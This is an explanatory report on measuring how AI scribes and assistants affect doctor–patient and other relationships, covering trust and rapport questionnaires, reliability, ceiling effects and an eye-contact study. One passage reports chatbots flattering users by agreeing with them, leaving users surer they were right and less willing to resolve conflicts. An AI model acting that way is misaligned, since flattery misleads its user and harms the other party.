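# Measuring whether AI assistance harms the human relationships it mediates

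## How an AI assistant can change the relationship between two people

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. For example, a patient sees her general practitioner about headaches that have lasted two months. The doctor asks to record the visit, she agrees, and a microphone on the desk picks up their conversation. The software transcribes it, selects the clinical details and arranges them as a note, which the doctor corrects and files in the patient's medical record. The time-and-motion study *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) counts ambient scribes among the uses of generative AI that health systems have adopted fastest. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) cites online polls in which the share of Australian general practitioners using a scribe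 rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025.

Hospitals and practices buy AI scribes mainly to save doctors' time, but the scribes may also change how doctors and patients interact. A doctor who doesn't have to type may look at the patient more. A patient who knows she is being recorded may leave out how much she drinks, and when she later reads the note, she may wonder which sentences the doctor thought about. Similar effects are possible when a manager lets AI draft feedback to an employee, when a teacher uses it to answer a student, or when someone asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague. In each case, one person chose the tool but some of its effects fall on the other, and those effects may be bad, good or too small to matter. Several studies have found no change or an improvement, so an evaluator has to treat harm as a hypothesis and test it.

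### The people and the qualities at stake

The user is the person who operates the assistant, here the doctor, and the other party is the other person in the relationship, here the patient. The roles swap if the patient later asks a chatbot whether the doctor took her seriously. Researchers call two people in a relationship a dyad when they study the pair as a unit.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a goal. The agent's involvement can range from correcting a spelling to writing a whole message, and the sender may choose among suggested replies or let the agent answer alone. The definition excludes conversations with a chatbot that represents nobody, such as when a person asks an assistant for advice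 about a colleague or turns to it instead of the colleague, although both habits can alter the relationship. An AI scribe's clinical note is a borderline case because it goes into the record and becomes a message to the patient only when she reads it.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person, based on the expectation that this person will do something that matters, even if one cannot monitor or control them. That expectation depends on the other person's ability (competence in a particular domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting them) and integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts, including honesty). The model concerns organisations, but it fits the visit to the doctor well enough. The patient who mentions her drinking accepts the risk of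 embarrassment and an entry in her record because she expects the doctor to use the information competently and for her good.

In the model, trust is separate from cooperation and from a person's general readiness to trust, and both distinctions matter for measurement. A patient may keep coming back only because no other doctor is within reach, so attendance is weak evidence of trust. One group of patients may also score higher than another because its members trust people more readily, even if a scribe made no difference.

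Rapport is mutual attention, warmth and coordination between people who are interacting. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) proposed these three components in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, and stressed that rapport exists only in the interaction and is not a trait of either person. One component can be present without another. Old friends in a heated argument may be well coordinated but not at all warm, and strangers on a busy crossing coordinate their steps without any interest in one another. They also proposed that warmth matters more in early meetings and coordination in later ones, while attention matters throughout. If they are right, an AI scribe could affect a first appointment quite differently from one in the tenth year.

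Observed attention is what a person can be seen to attend to, such as a doctor's gaze resting on the patient. Felt attention is how much attention the other person feels they are receiving. An evaluator who measures only one cannot infer the other. A doctor can type and listen closely while the patient feels ignored, or keep steady eye contact while thinking about something else. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal allow that people can display interest they do not have, and that the display may still produce a feeling of rapport in the other person.

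### Five routes of influence

An AI assistant can affect a relationship in five ways: it can change the words two people use with each other, change how they read messages they suspect it helped write, free up or take up their attention, advise one of them about the other, or replace contact between them. Each of these can help or harm the relationship.

Suppose the doctor lets an assistant draft the message that explains the patient's test results. The patient reads sentences the doctor would not have written, and any change this makes in her view of the doctor is a content effect, meaning that it comes from what the AI wrote or altered, whether or not anyone knows about the AI. The change may be welcome. Gong, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *In the Middle, Not on Top*, describe CLEAR, a messaging system for patients and clinicians that restates medical instructions in plain language. Patients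 in their studies felt more confident that they understood their care, but the researchers also warn that a tidy summary can make a provisional judgement look settled. To find a content effect, an evaluator would give either the original or the altered text to readers who don't know about the AI, then compare how warm and competent the two groups think the sender is.

A suspicion effect, by contrast, is a change that comes from believing or being told that AI was used, and it can occur even when no AI was involved. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles less when they thought a machine had written them. They also ask whether an automated birthday greeting loses its value once the recipient sees how little effort it took. If suspicion has an effect, readers should rate identical words differently depending on who or what they believe wrote them.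 In the clinic, suspicion can also change what patients say. Ursin and Salloch quote a remark, from a study of consent to scribes, that people choose their words more carefully when they know they are being recorded. Patients affected in this way would make fewer sensitive disclosures in recorded visits. But knowing about the AI sometimes protects a relationship. Hancock and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people whose text conversation had gone badly blamed their partner less if AI had suggested replies.

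The case for scribes rests largely on attention, since doctors who type while patients talk divide theirs. Ursin and Salloch report that studies of scribes consistently find more eye contact and active listening. These benefits could shrink if the doctor spends the visit checking the draft. Small talk could also decline if both people gradually confine themselves to what belongs in a note. An evaluator would look for changes in how long the doctor looks at the patient, whether the doctor follows up remarks made in passing, and how attended to the patient feels. Saving time does not necessarily improve communication. According to *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), a scribe cut documentation time by about 43 seconds per consultation, but neither patients nor doctors perceived better communication.

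An assistant can affect a relationship even when it handles none of the messages between the two people. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the assistant has only that user's account. In *Affective AI Safety*, a largely conceptual paper, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users makes this risky. They cite research in which people who had consulted an agreeable system felt surer that they were right and were less willing to resolve the conflict. The harm then falls on the other person, who never used the system and may not know that it played a part. In interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants saw little or no effect of AI advice on their relationships, and others thought it had helped them understand the other person's point of view. The interviews included only the users,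 which is a serious limitation here. It would be a sign of harm if users conceded and apologised less after taking advice, and a sign of help if they could state the other party's position in terms that party accepts.

Displacement is the loss of contact between people because one of them turned to the AI instead. Ifländer and colleagues fear that someone used to talking to an AI that never misunderstands or takes offence will find other people harder to tolerate. Displacement can show up as fewer questions, messages and meetings, but a drop in these doesn't always mean the relationship has suffered. Gong and colleagues designed CLEAR for clinicians who see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. In their user study of eight clinicians and twenty patients, patients said that asking the AI felt safer when a question seemed too basic, and that they came to the next appointment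 with more precise questions. The study is too small to show that this is typical, but it suggests that an evaluator would have to record what people still talk about as well as how often they talk.

An AI assistant can affect a relationship in several ways at once, and some of these effects may oppose each other. During a medical visit, an AI scribe may free the doctor to look at the patient but also make the patient guarded. If an evaluator uses one overall score of "relationship quality", the two effects could cancel out, and the evaluator would report no change.

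### Why the usual tests miss these effects

Most tests of an assistant score its output or ask its users whether they like it. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 23 generally low-quality studies of AI scribes, 14 of which together showed a moderate fall in doctors' documentation workload. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) used editing records for notes from 1,295 clinicians and survey answers from 177 of them. Neither source included answers from patients. Some of the co-authors worked for Tandem Health, a scribe vendor.

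Even when an evaluation covers the relationship, it may survey the wrong person. Physicians and psychologists in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026) associated the scribe with more attentive interactions during consultations. These clinicians can judge whether they felt less distracted, but only the patients could have told the researchers whether they felt more attended to.

General-purpose assistants have the same blind spot. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the "single-user assumption", under which developers organise an assistant's memory, permissions and goals around one person. The people who rate a model's answers during training also see individual responses, as Ifländer and colleagues point out, so they cannot see what a year of such responses does to a marriage or a team. For example, every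 AI-drafted message a manager sends could pass a check for politeness while the employee receiving them slowly concludes that nobody is paying attention.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and extracted 118 instances of risk to users or the people around them. Only seven of those instances came from healthcare and two from education, although assistants are already in use in both settings. The review cannot show how common harm is, because it included only studies that described an identifiable risk. That rule excluded 65 papers, and it would have excluded any study in which an assistant left everyone's relationships unchanged.

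### Harm and justified loss of trust

Imagine that the patient writes to her doctor about a new symptom and gets a warm, sensible reply. Months later she learns that an assistant drafted the reply and the doctor sent it without ever reading her message. She trusts the doctor less, which is reasonable because she has learned something true about how the doctor treats her messages. A questionnaire would still record her loss of trust as damage.

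Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is in the patient's mind, from trustworthiness, which depends on the doctor. The two can diverge. Some people, they note, repeatedly trust when most others would see no reason to, and some withhold trust despite good reasons to give it. A loss of trust is justified when it brings the patient's view closer to what the doctor's conduct deserves, and unjustified when the conduct gave no grounds for it. For example, a doctor might read a patient's message carefully, write the reply and use AI only to fix the grammar. If the patient sees an "AI-assisted" label and concludes that nobody read her message, her loss of trust is unjustified, and the relationship has been harmed. When a patient loses trust because the doctor really was careless, the wrong lies in the carelessness, which the assistant made easier to commit and to hide.

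If the first patient had never found out what was hidden from her, her trust score would have stayed high and shown no problem. An evaluator who relied on trust scores alone would therefore end up favouring concealment. Evaluators also need independent evidence of whether the doctor opened the message, what the doctor changed in the draft, and whether the reply answered the question. Editing records like those that Sanmark and colleagues analysed could supply some of this evidence, although a doctor may read a good draft closely and change nothing.

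Some cases will stay disputed. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, integrity depends on principles that the trusting person accepts, and some patients may believe that a doctor should write such replies personally. Whether their loss of trust is justified depends on what doctors owe patients, which an evaluator can't settle by reporting how many patients feel this way.

### Stating the hypothesis

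The claim that an AI scribe harms the doctor–patient relationship is too vague to test. It leaves open whose experience counts, and whether the comparison is with a doctor who types the notes or one who has a human note-taker. A testable version specifies four things.

| Blank | Filled in for the visit |
|---|---|
| Who? | Adult patients of the practice, who are the other party |
| Which quality? | Felt attention, in the patients' own ratings |
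| Compared with what? | Visits to the same doctors when they write their own notes |
| Over what period? | From the first recorded visit to six months later |

The comparison keeps the doctors the same because some doctors make nearly every patient feel heard, with or without software. Six months is a judgement call. It leaves time for unease about the microphone to wear off, and for small talk to dwindle if Ursin and Salloch's worry is sound. The hypothesis is that, over six months, patients whose doctors use the scribe will feel less attended to than patients who see the same doctors without it. Equal ratings, or higher ones with the scribe, would count against the hypothesis.

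## Questionnaires for trust, rapport and attention

The hypothesis about the scribe concerns how much attention patients feel they get, so an evaluator has to decide what to ask them. Researchers have developed and tested many questionnaires about relationships. These don't mention AI, so patients can answer the same questions whether or not their doctor uses a scribe. But researchers did not design them with AI assistants in mind, and no single questionnaire covers trust, rapport and felt attention equally well.

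### Questionnaires for patients

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure comes closest to measuring felt attention. Patients rate how good the doctor was at ten things, including really listening, letting them tell their story and being interested in them as a whole person. The instructions in the copy hosted by UC San Diego refer to "today's consultation". Translations need their own checks. *Reliability and validity of the Croatian version of Consultation and Relational Empathy* (Hanževački, Jakovina and colleagues, 2015) reports less consistent answers among 568 patients of Croatian general practitioners than *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports in China.

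The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes CG-CAHPS, a survey of patients' experiences. Answers to four of its questions form a single score, the communication composite. In the version that Hays, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested in *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality of the Consumer Assessment*, patients report how often in the past six months the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, respected what they had to say and spent enough time with them.

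An evaluator could measure a patient's trust in a doctor with the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale or the Trust in Physician Scale. Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall (2005) cut the Wake Forest scale from ten statements to five in *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician*. The five statements cover the doctor's competence, honesty and loyalty to the patient's interests, as well as overall trust. The paper's definition of trust, like that of Mayer and colleagues, centres on vulnerability.

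The nine-item Patient-Doctor Relationship Questionnaire (PDRQ-9) is broader and covers the doctor's helping attitude as patients experience it. *The patient-doctor relationship questionnaire (PDRQ-9)* (Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs, 2026) reviews 66 studies that used it. The review is not independent, because Van Der Feltz-Cornelis led the team that developed the questionnaire.

The Working Alliance Inventory comes from psychotherapy and measures whether patient and therapist agree on the goals of treatment and on its tasks, and how strong their bond is. Among these questionnaires, the bond items come closest to measuring rapport. Therapists can answer a matching version, as clinicians did in *Working Alliance in Patients with Severe Mental Illness*. Hunik, Galvin and colleagues (2020) studied the inventory outside psychotherapy in *Exploring the psychometric properties of the Working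 Alliance Inventory in general practice*.

The table below gives two kinds of reliability. Cronbach's alpha shows how closely people's answers to different items agree, and retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Both have a maximum of 1. Patients answer all five questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Items and scoring | One item, paraphrased | Reliability | Main weakness here |
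|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE: empathy in one consultation | 10 items, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent); total 10–50 | How good was the doctor at really listening? | Alpha 0.93 in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*; 0.77 in Hanževački and colleagues | Covers a single visit, so slow changes are easy to miss |
| CG-CAHPS composite: communication | 4 items, from 1 (never) to 4 (always); average, or share of top answers | How often did the doctor listen carefully to you? | Alpha 0.92 in Hays and colleagues | Most patients give the top answer |
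| Wake Forest, short form: trust | 5 items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree); total 5–25 | The doctor sometimes puts convenience before my medical needs (reversed) | Alpha 0.87, retest 0.71 in Dugan and colleagues | Tested by telephone, with English speakers only |
| PDRQ-9: the relationship overall | 9 items, from 1 to 5; total 9–45 | My doctor has enough time for me | Average alpha 0.91, retest 0.61 to 0.74 in Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs | Does not separate trust from attention |
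| Working Alliance Inventory: goals, tasks and bond | 36 or 12 items, on five- or seven-point scales | My therapist and I respect each other | Alpha 0.94 for patients, 0.92 for clinicians in *Working Alliance in Patients with Severe Mental Illness* | Goals and tasks suit a course of treatment better than a short visit |

Scoring is simple but easy to get wrong. A patient who agrees with all five Wake Forest statements should score 18. Agreement counts as 4 on four of them, but the statement about the doctor's convenience is a criticism, so agreement with it counts as 2. An evaluator who forgot to reverse that item would record 20. On the CARE measure, patients may tick "does not apply". *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that the study's software had stored this answer as zero and that the researchers recoded it as missing.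 With the zeros left in, a patient who rated eight items "excellent" and ticked "does not apply" for two would have scored 40. The usual rule replaces up to two missing answers with the average of the others, which gives that patient the full 50.

### Questionnaires for schools and workplaces

In Robert Pianta's Student-Teacher Relationship Scale, a teacher rates 28 statements, or 15 in the short form, from 1 to 5 for one child. The statements cover closeness, conflict and the child's dependency on the teacher. One is roughly that the two have a warm relationship. Answers about dependency tend to be the least consistent. A larger problem is that only the teacher answers, so if a teacher uses an AI assistant to reply to students, the scale records the view of the assistant's user but not the student's.

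Helma Koomen and Frank Jellesma developed the Student Perception of Affective Relationship with Teacher Scale for children in the later years of primary school. The children answer the items themselves. These cover closeness, conflict and negative expectations, and include whether the child tells the teacher about things that matter. An evaluator would have to check that the wording makes sense to teenagers or university students before using the scale with them.

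The usual questionnaire for workplaces is LMX-7, which measures leader–member exchange, the quality of the working relationship between a manager and an employee. The employee answers seven questions on five-point scales, including one about how well the manager understands the employee's problems and needs at work, and the answers add up to between 7 and 35. Managers can answer a mirrored version. The single total is convenient, but an evaluator could not tell from a fall in it whether employees felt less understood or merely expected less practical support.

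Daniel McAllister's two trust scales, published in 1995, measure cognition-based trust, which is confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability, and affect-based trust, which is confidence in the colleague's care and concern. The first scale has six items and the second has five, all rated on seven points. An employee might agree that a manager takes the job seriously but disagree that they can talk freely with that manager about difficulties. If AI drafting made a manager's feedback more thorough but less personal, cognition-based trust could rise while affect-based trust fell. McAllister developed the scales with managers who rated their peers, so an evaluator should test them again before employees use them to rate a boss.

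### Choosing what to ask and whom

A patient who fills in the CARE measure after a recorded visit rates that visit. Her PDRQ-9 answers may draw on ten years with the same doctor, in which case one distracted appointment would barely change her score. Single-visit questionnaires therefore suit immediate effects, such as a doctor looking up more because there is nothing to type, while relationship questionnaires suit effects that build up, such as a slow loss of small talk. The hypothesis in the previous section involves both kinds of effect, so one reasonable plan is to collect CARE ratings after visits in the first and sixth months, and Wake Forest scores before the doctor starts using the scribe and again at six months.

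The six-month period in CG-CAHPS is a problem when a study compares shorter periods. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a trial in which UCLA Health researchers planned to analyse surveys about doctors who had a scribe, or did not, for two months. If patients answered about the previous six months, some will have combined visits with and without a scribe in a single answer, which would make any effect look smaller. AHRQ has also drafted a version about the most recent visit only, which its *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey* labels "beta" because AHRQ has not yet field-tested it.

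When and where patients answer can also affect their ratings. AHRQ advises clinics not to hand the survey out in the office, partly because patients may then give more positive ratings than they do by post or telephone. Ratings also tend to be higher soon after a visit. If a practice collected ratings of scribe visits on a tablet at the desk and sent everyone else the questionnaire by post, the scribe could appear to improve ratings even if it had no effect.

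A general question, such as a rating of the doctor from 0 to 10, is quick to answer, but it mixes attention with everything else a patient likes or dislikes. Specific questions are better for finding out what changed, but the answers to them tend to overlap. Of the 14 studies that tested whether the PDRQ-9's items fall into distinct groups, all but one found a single dimension, according to Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs. In a study of 180 patients in Detroit, one factor accounted for 78% of the variation in answers. People who like their doctor rate nearly everything highly, including things they had little chance to observe. An evaluator who wants to know whether patients feel they have the doctor's attention should specify in advance that the listening item is the main result and treat the other items as context.

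The last choice is whether to question one person or both. In the Detroit study, the doctors also rated how difficult they found each patient. These ratings had a correlation of only −0.22 with the patients' PDRQ-9 scores, which means the two shared about 5% of their variation, so a doctor's account is a poor substitute for the patient's. The doctor's account is still worth having, because a scribe could make visits more pleasant for one person and leave the other indifferent. Comparing the two accounts requires asking both people the same questions. *Working alliance, interpersonal trust and perceived coercion in mental health review hearings* uses versions of the short Working Alliance Inventory and a trust scale that were reworded so that patients and clinicians could rate each other on matching items.

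### Reliability

Reliability is the extent to which scores reflect real differences between people or occasions and not chance. Cronbach's alpha captures one part of this. When the items vary to a similar degree, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.7 give an alpha of 2.8 / 3.1, or 0.90. An alpha of 0.70 or more is acceptable by the convention in AHRQ's *Comparability of Results for the 2.0 and 3.0 Versions of the CAHPS*. Adding items raises alpha even if the new items are no better than the others, which is partly why the ten-item Wake Forest scale reached 0.92 and the five-item version 0.87.

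A scale with a good alpha in one group can have a poor one in another. In *Examining associations between medical fear and perceptions of provider trust, provider empathy*, the ten-item Wake Forest scale had an alpha of only 0.52 among college students. A single item can sometimes cause a low alpha. In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Chinese outpatients answered a six-item version of the trust scale that included the statement that the doctor did not listen carefully. Even after reverse scoring, patients who trusted their doctor more seemed to feel less listened to, perhaps because many had overlooked the "not". Without that item, alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.90. An evaluator should calculate alpha for each new group and check every item separately, especially any item about listening.

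Alpha comes from a single sitting, so it cannot show whether scores are stable. Dugan and colleagues questioned 306 people again after two months and found a retest correlation of 0.71. That correlation and the spread of scores (a standard deviation of 3.13 points in their national sample) give a rough estimate of how much one patient's score varies by chance. The typical error in one score is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability, here 3.13 × √0.29, or about 1.7 points. A change between two scores includes the error in both, so 95% of chance changes would fall within about 4.7 points in either direction.

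On a scale from 5 to 25, a patient's score can drop by three points without any change in her trust. Some people's trust will have changed during the two months, so the calculation somewhat overstates the error. Averages over many patients are much steadier because chance rises and falls largely cancel out. The questionnaire can therefore show whether a scribe affects a practice's patients in general, but it is poor at identifying which individual relationships have suffered.

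Evaluators may want to compare doctors to find those whose patients react badly to the scribe. That requires patients of the same doctor to agree with each other more than with patients of other doctors. Hays and colleagues had 133 completed CG-CAHPS surveys about 16 clinicians, or roughly eight each. Alpha for the communication composite was 0.92, but its reliability for telling the clinicians apart was zero, because patients of one clinician differed among themselves as much as patients of different clinicians did. AHRQ used nearly the same questions but had about 200 respondents per practice site, with almost 457,000 surveys from about 2,200 sites, and found a reliability of 0.86 for telling sites apart. A ranking of doctors based on eight surveys each would be mostly noise, whether or not the doctors used AI.

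### Ceiling effects and sensitivity to change

Patients tend to rate their doctors very highly. In HCAHPS (2026), the US national survey of hospital patients, 78% gave the best possible answer, "always", when asked how often doctors listened carefully. Scores therefore bunch at the top of the scale, a ceiling effect that hides differences among satisfied patients. A patient who thinks her doctor is the best listener she has ever met may tick the same box as one who simply has no complaints.

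A real benefit would have more room to show up on the short Wake Forest trust scale than on the CAHPS communication score, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. In *Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS®) survey of experiences*, which used an early version of the survey about single visits, the average communication score was 94.15 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 14.69. Even if every patient had given a perfect score, the average would have risen by only 5.85 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. On the Wake Forest scale, the average of 20.43 was almost 1.5 standard deviations below the maximum of 25.

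The ceiling can also hide harm. Although scores have room to fall, a patient who was delighted with her doctor can become merely content and still tick "always". Her score changes only once her opinion drops below the level at which she would tick "always". These questionnaires are therefore worst at detecting a small loss of warmth among very satisfied patients, which an evaluator might expect when a doctor becomes slightly more formal in front of a microphone.

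A questionnaire is sensitive to change if its scores move when the relationship does. There is little evidence on whether the PDRQ-9 is sensitive in this way. In one study that Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs include, 55 young people with diabetes in Romania took part in a psychological programme, and their average score rose from about 19 to 33 out of 45, so scores can move a long way when they start low. In another, Italian patients with neuroendocrine tumours averaged 39.24 in one wave of the COVID-19 pandemic and 39.15 in the next. Their relationships with their doctors may have held steady, or the scale may have been too coarse to show a shift. The same two explanations would apply if an evaluator found no difference after introducing a scribe.

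Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs try to reduce the crowding of PDRQ-9 totals at the upper end by converting them into scores with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, based on a representative sample of the German population. By their formula, a step from 30 to 31 on the original scale adds about 1.2 points to the converted score, and a step from 44 to 45 adds about 2.1. However, everyone with a perfect 45 still gets the same converted score. The method is more useful for identifying poor relationships, and they classify totals of 34 or less as "challenged" to varying degrees.

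Applying those thresholds outside Germany would be risky. The average total was about 30 among 6,160 primary care patients in Brazil and 42 among 560 cancer patients in Spain. This gap may reflect both better care and different habits of answering. Earlier researchers also set different thresholds for a good relationship, from 29 in a Mexican study to 43.4 in an American one. Comparing patients within the same practice is safer than judging them by a threshold from another country.

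An evaluator can also look at doctors whose scores have more room to improve. The UCLA researchers planned a separate analysis of doctors whose communication scores were in the bottom third before the trial. If scribes help doctors pay attention, the improvement should be easiest to see in this group. Low scores tend to move back towards the average anyway, so these doctors have to be compared with low-scoring doctors who did not get a scribe.

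### Top scores and averages

Many clinics summarise their surveys by the top-box score, the percentage of answers in the best category. The alternative is the mean, which takes every category into account. *National racial/ethnic and geographic disparities in experiences with health care* gives the example of a patient who answers four questions with "always", "always", "never" and "sometimes". Each "always" counts as 100 and every other answer as 0, so her top-box score is 50. It would still be 50 if she had answered "usually" instead of "never" and "sometimes", although those answers would describe a much better experience.

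The invented figures below show how this can mislead. They are 100 patients' answers, at three points in time, when asked how often their doctor listened carefully. In the mean, "never" counts as 1 and "always" as 4.

| | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Top-box score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 3.80 |
| After three months | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 80% | 3.60 |
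| After six months | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 3.60 |

In the first three months, 15 patients went from feeling listened to most of the time to feeling listened to rarely or not at all. The mean score dropped from 3.80 to 3.60, but the top-box score, the share of patients who answered "always", didn't change because none of the 15 had chosen "always" before. A clinic that tracked only the top-box score would miss the worst change of the year.

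Between the third month and the sixth, the neglected patients' answers recover, but 20 other patients go from "always" to "usually". The top-box score falls by 20 points while the mean stays the same, because the gains at the bottom of the scale offset the losses at the top. Whether the practice is better off depends on whether helping a few badly neglected patients matters more than slightly disappointing many others. Nobody can judge that from a summary number, so an evaluator should publish the full distribution of answers.

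An evaluator can make almost any assistant look harmless by calculating both the mean and the top-box score, then reporting whichever is more favorable. The UCLA researchers made the mean of the communication composite their main outcome, and the top-box score and the four individual questions secondary outcomes.

The questions also have to stay the same. When AHRQ shortened the communication composite from six questions to four, the average top-box score rose from 84% to 87%, even though AHRQ calculated both figures from the same completed surveys. A clinic that switched to the shorter version in the month it introduced a scribe could mistake the three-point rise for a benefit of the scribe.

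### Leading questions

The question "Did the AI help your doctor focus on you?" is leading because its wording implies a benefit. A patient who answers "no" might mean that the scribe made no difference or that it made things worse, and the evaluator cannot tell which. If the question mentions AI, answers may also reflect the patient's opinion of AI in general or a wish to be polite about the doctor's new tool.

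The question also lacks a comparison group, because only patients who had a scribe in the room can answer it. Each patient has to imagine the same visit without the scribe and judge the difference, and someone who has never seen this doctor before has no basis for doing so. If 80% say yes, the scribe may have greatly changed the visits, or the doctor may always have been attentive.

In the study *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 31 physicians and psychologists used a scribe for four weeks and then rated six positive statements about its effect on their contact with patients. 71% agreed to some extent that it made them more attentive. The study had no ratings from before the scribe and no comparison group. Answers to the six items were so similar (alpha 0.98) that the researchers thought they might reflect one narrow aspect of the interaction. The researchers also acknowledged that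 positive wording may encourage people to agree. Clinicians who thought well of AI in general tended to give higher ratings (correlation 0.47), but the researchers measured those attitudes only afterwards, so a good experience with the scribe may have improved the attitudes as well.

It is better to ask every patient how often the doctor listened carefully and let the evaluator compare the groups, so that patients report only what they experienced. Questions about the scribe itself can still be useful, for example to find out why ratings fell. They should come at the end so that they do not influence the earlier answers. The rehabilitation researchers suspected that their questionnaires had influenced clinicians' later written comments. Questions about the scribe should also let patients report harm: "Did the recording make it easier or harder to talk to your doctor, or did it make no difference?"

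### When "listened" changes its meaning

Even with neutral wording, patients who know about the AI may understand the same words differently. Before the scribe, a patient might see the doctor typing what she said and take it as a sign of listening. Once software takes the notes, she may expect eye contact and a good follow-up question before she ticks "always". Her rating could then fall even though the doctor listens as well as before. Another patient might read an unusually complete note and conclude that the doctor caught every word, when the software did. Psychologists call this kind of change a response shift, meaning that the standard or meaning behind an answer changes, even if the experience itself does not.

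People can also be unsure whom they are rating. The Working Alliance Inventory was made for therapists, but *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* uses it to measure parents' alliance with a chatbot. If an assistant drafts some of a doctor's messages, a patient who rates "communication" may be rating the doctor, the software or both. The short Wake Forest scale reduces this risk because the doctor's name appears in every statement.

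A test for measurement invariance checks whether people with the same overall opinion choose the same answers to each item, whichever group they belong to. A Spanish study of 560 cancer patients, included in Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs's review, found that the PDRQ-9 passed this test across sex, age and tumour site. An evaluator could run the same test on patients with and without an AI scribe. If the two groups gave equal ratings for respect, explanations and time, but the scribe group rated listening lower, the test could flag this difference. It would not show whether the patients' idea of listening had changed or their doctors were really listening less. The test could also miss a change if the AI made patients stricter about every item at once.

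To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to find out what patients mean by their answers. Hays and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question. They made this recommendation after respondents made more mistakes following the instructions in their simplified version of CG-CAHPS than in the standard one. An interviewer could ask a few patients from each group what the doctor did that made them choose "usually" instead of "always". The evaluator could also ask all patients to read the same short description of a visit and rate how carefully the fictional doctor listened. If patients in the scribe group give lower ratings, they are probably applying a stricter standard, which may also explain some of the fall in their own doctors' ratings.

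## Measuring behaviour: eye contact, conversation and costly choices

A patient's idea of good listening may change once software takes the notes, so it helps to have measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the visit. An evaluator can time how long the doctor looks at the patient, count what each of them says, and record whether the patient mentions something embarrassing. These measures still need interpretation, because a doctor may look at a patient out of interest, worry or habit.

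### Timing eye contact

Researchers at Singapore General Hospital timed eye contact in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Nine clinicians from seven specialties each picked two clinic sessions within two weeks of each other. In one session they used the hospital's own AI scribe, Note Buddy, and in the other they typed their notes. An observer sat in the room and timed how long the clinician looked directly at the patient. Five observers took part, and each clinician had the same one in both sessions.

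The observers timed 169 consultations, 78 with the scribe and 91 without. Eye contact took up 69.6% of the average visit without the scribe and 77.1% with it. After allowing for differences between clinicians and between new and returning patients, the researchers estimated a rise of 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.0. Eight of the nine clinicians made more eye contact when they used the scribe.

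The change looks smaller in minutes. Visits averaged 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.0 minutes of eye contact without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a gain of about 25 seconds. The larger change was in the time clinicians spent looking elsewhere, which fell from about 3.5 minutes to 2.5.

The clinicians chose which session would have the scribe, which weakens the comparison. The proportion of new patients was similar (33% with the scribe, 31% without), but a clinician who expected a morning of difficult cases could have saved the scribe for an easier session. Tossing a coin to decide would have prevented this with almost no effort.

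The observers also knew which sessions used the scribe. Deciding whether a glance towards the patient counts as eye contact takes judgement, and an observer who expects an improvement may count more glances. Keeping the same observer for both sessions removes differences between observers but not the effect of each observer's expectations. The researchers used only one observer per session because they thought a second in the room would be intrusive, so they could not check whether two observers would have agreed. The clinicians knew that someone was watching them, and some may have wanted their hospital's own software to do well.

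Observers were timing the work, so clinicians had to finish their notes during the visit or immediately afterwards. This may also have biased the comparison. A doctor who normally looks at the patient and writes the note in the evening may have typed more than usual in the session without the scribe. That would make the scribe look more helpful than it is in ordinary practice.

The study was open only to clinicians who had produced at least 30 notes with the scribe in the previous three months, and doctors who disliked it had probably stopped using it by then. The result therefore suggests what practised users can achieve, and an evaluator should not expect it in the first month after a clinic buys a scribe.

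The researchers also surveyed 39 patients of four of the clinicians, but only after visits with the scribe, so there was no comparison group. Twenty-seven agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, but the question was leading. Doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis, so the survey may have missed the visits in which attention mattered most.

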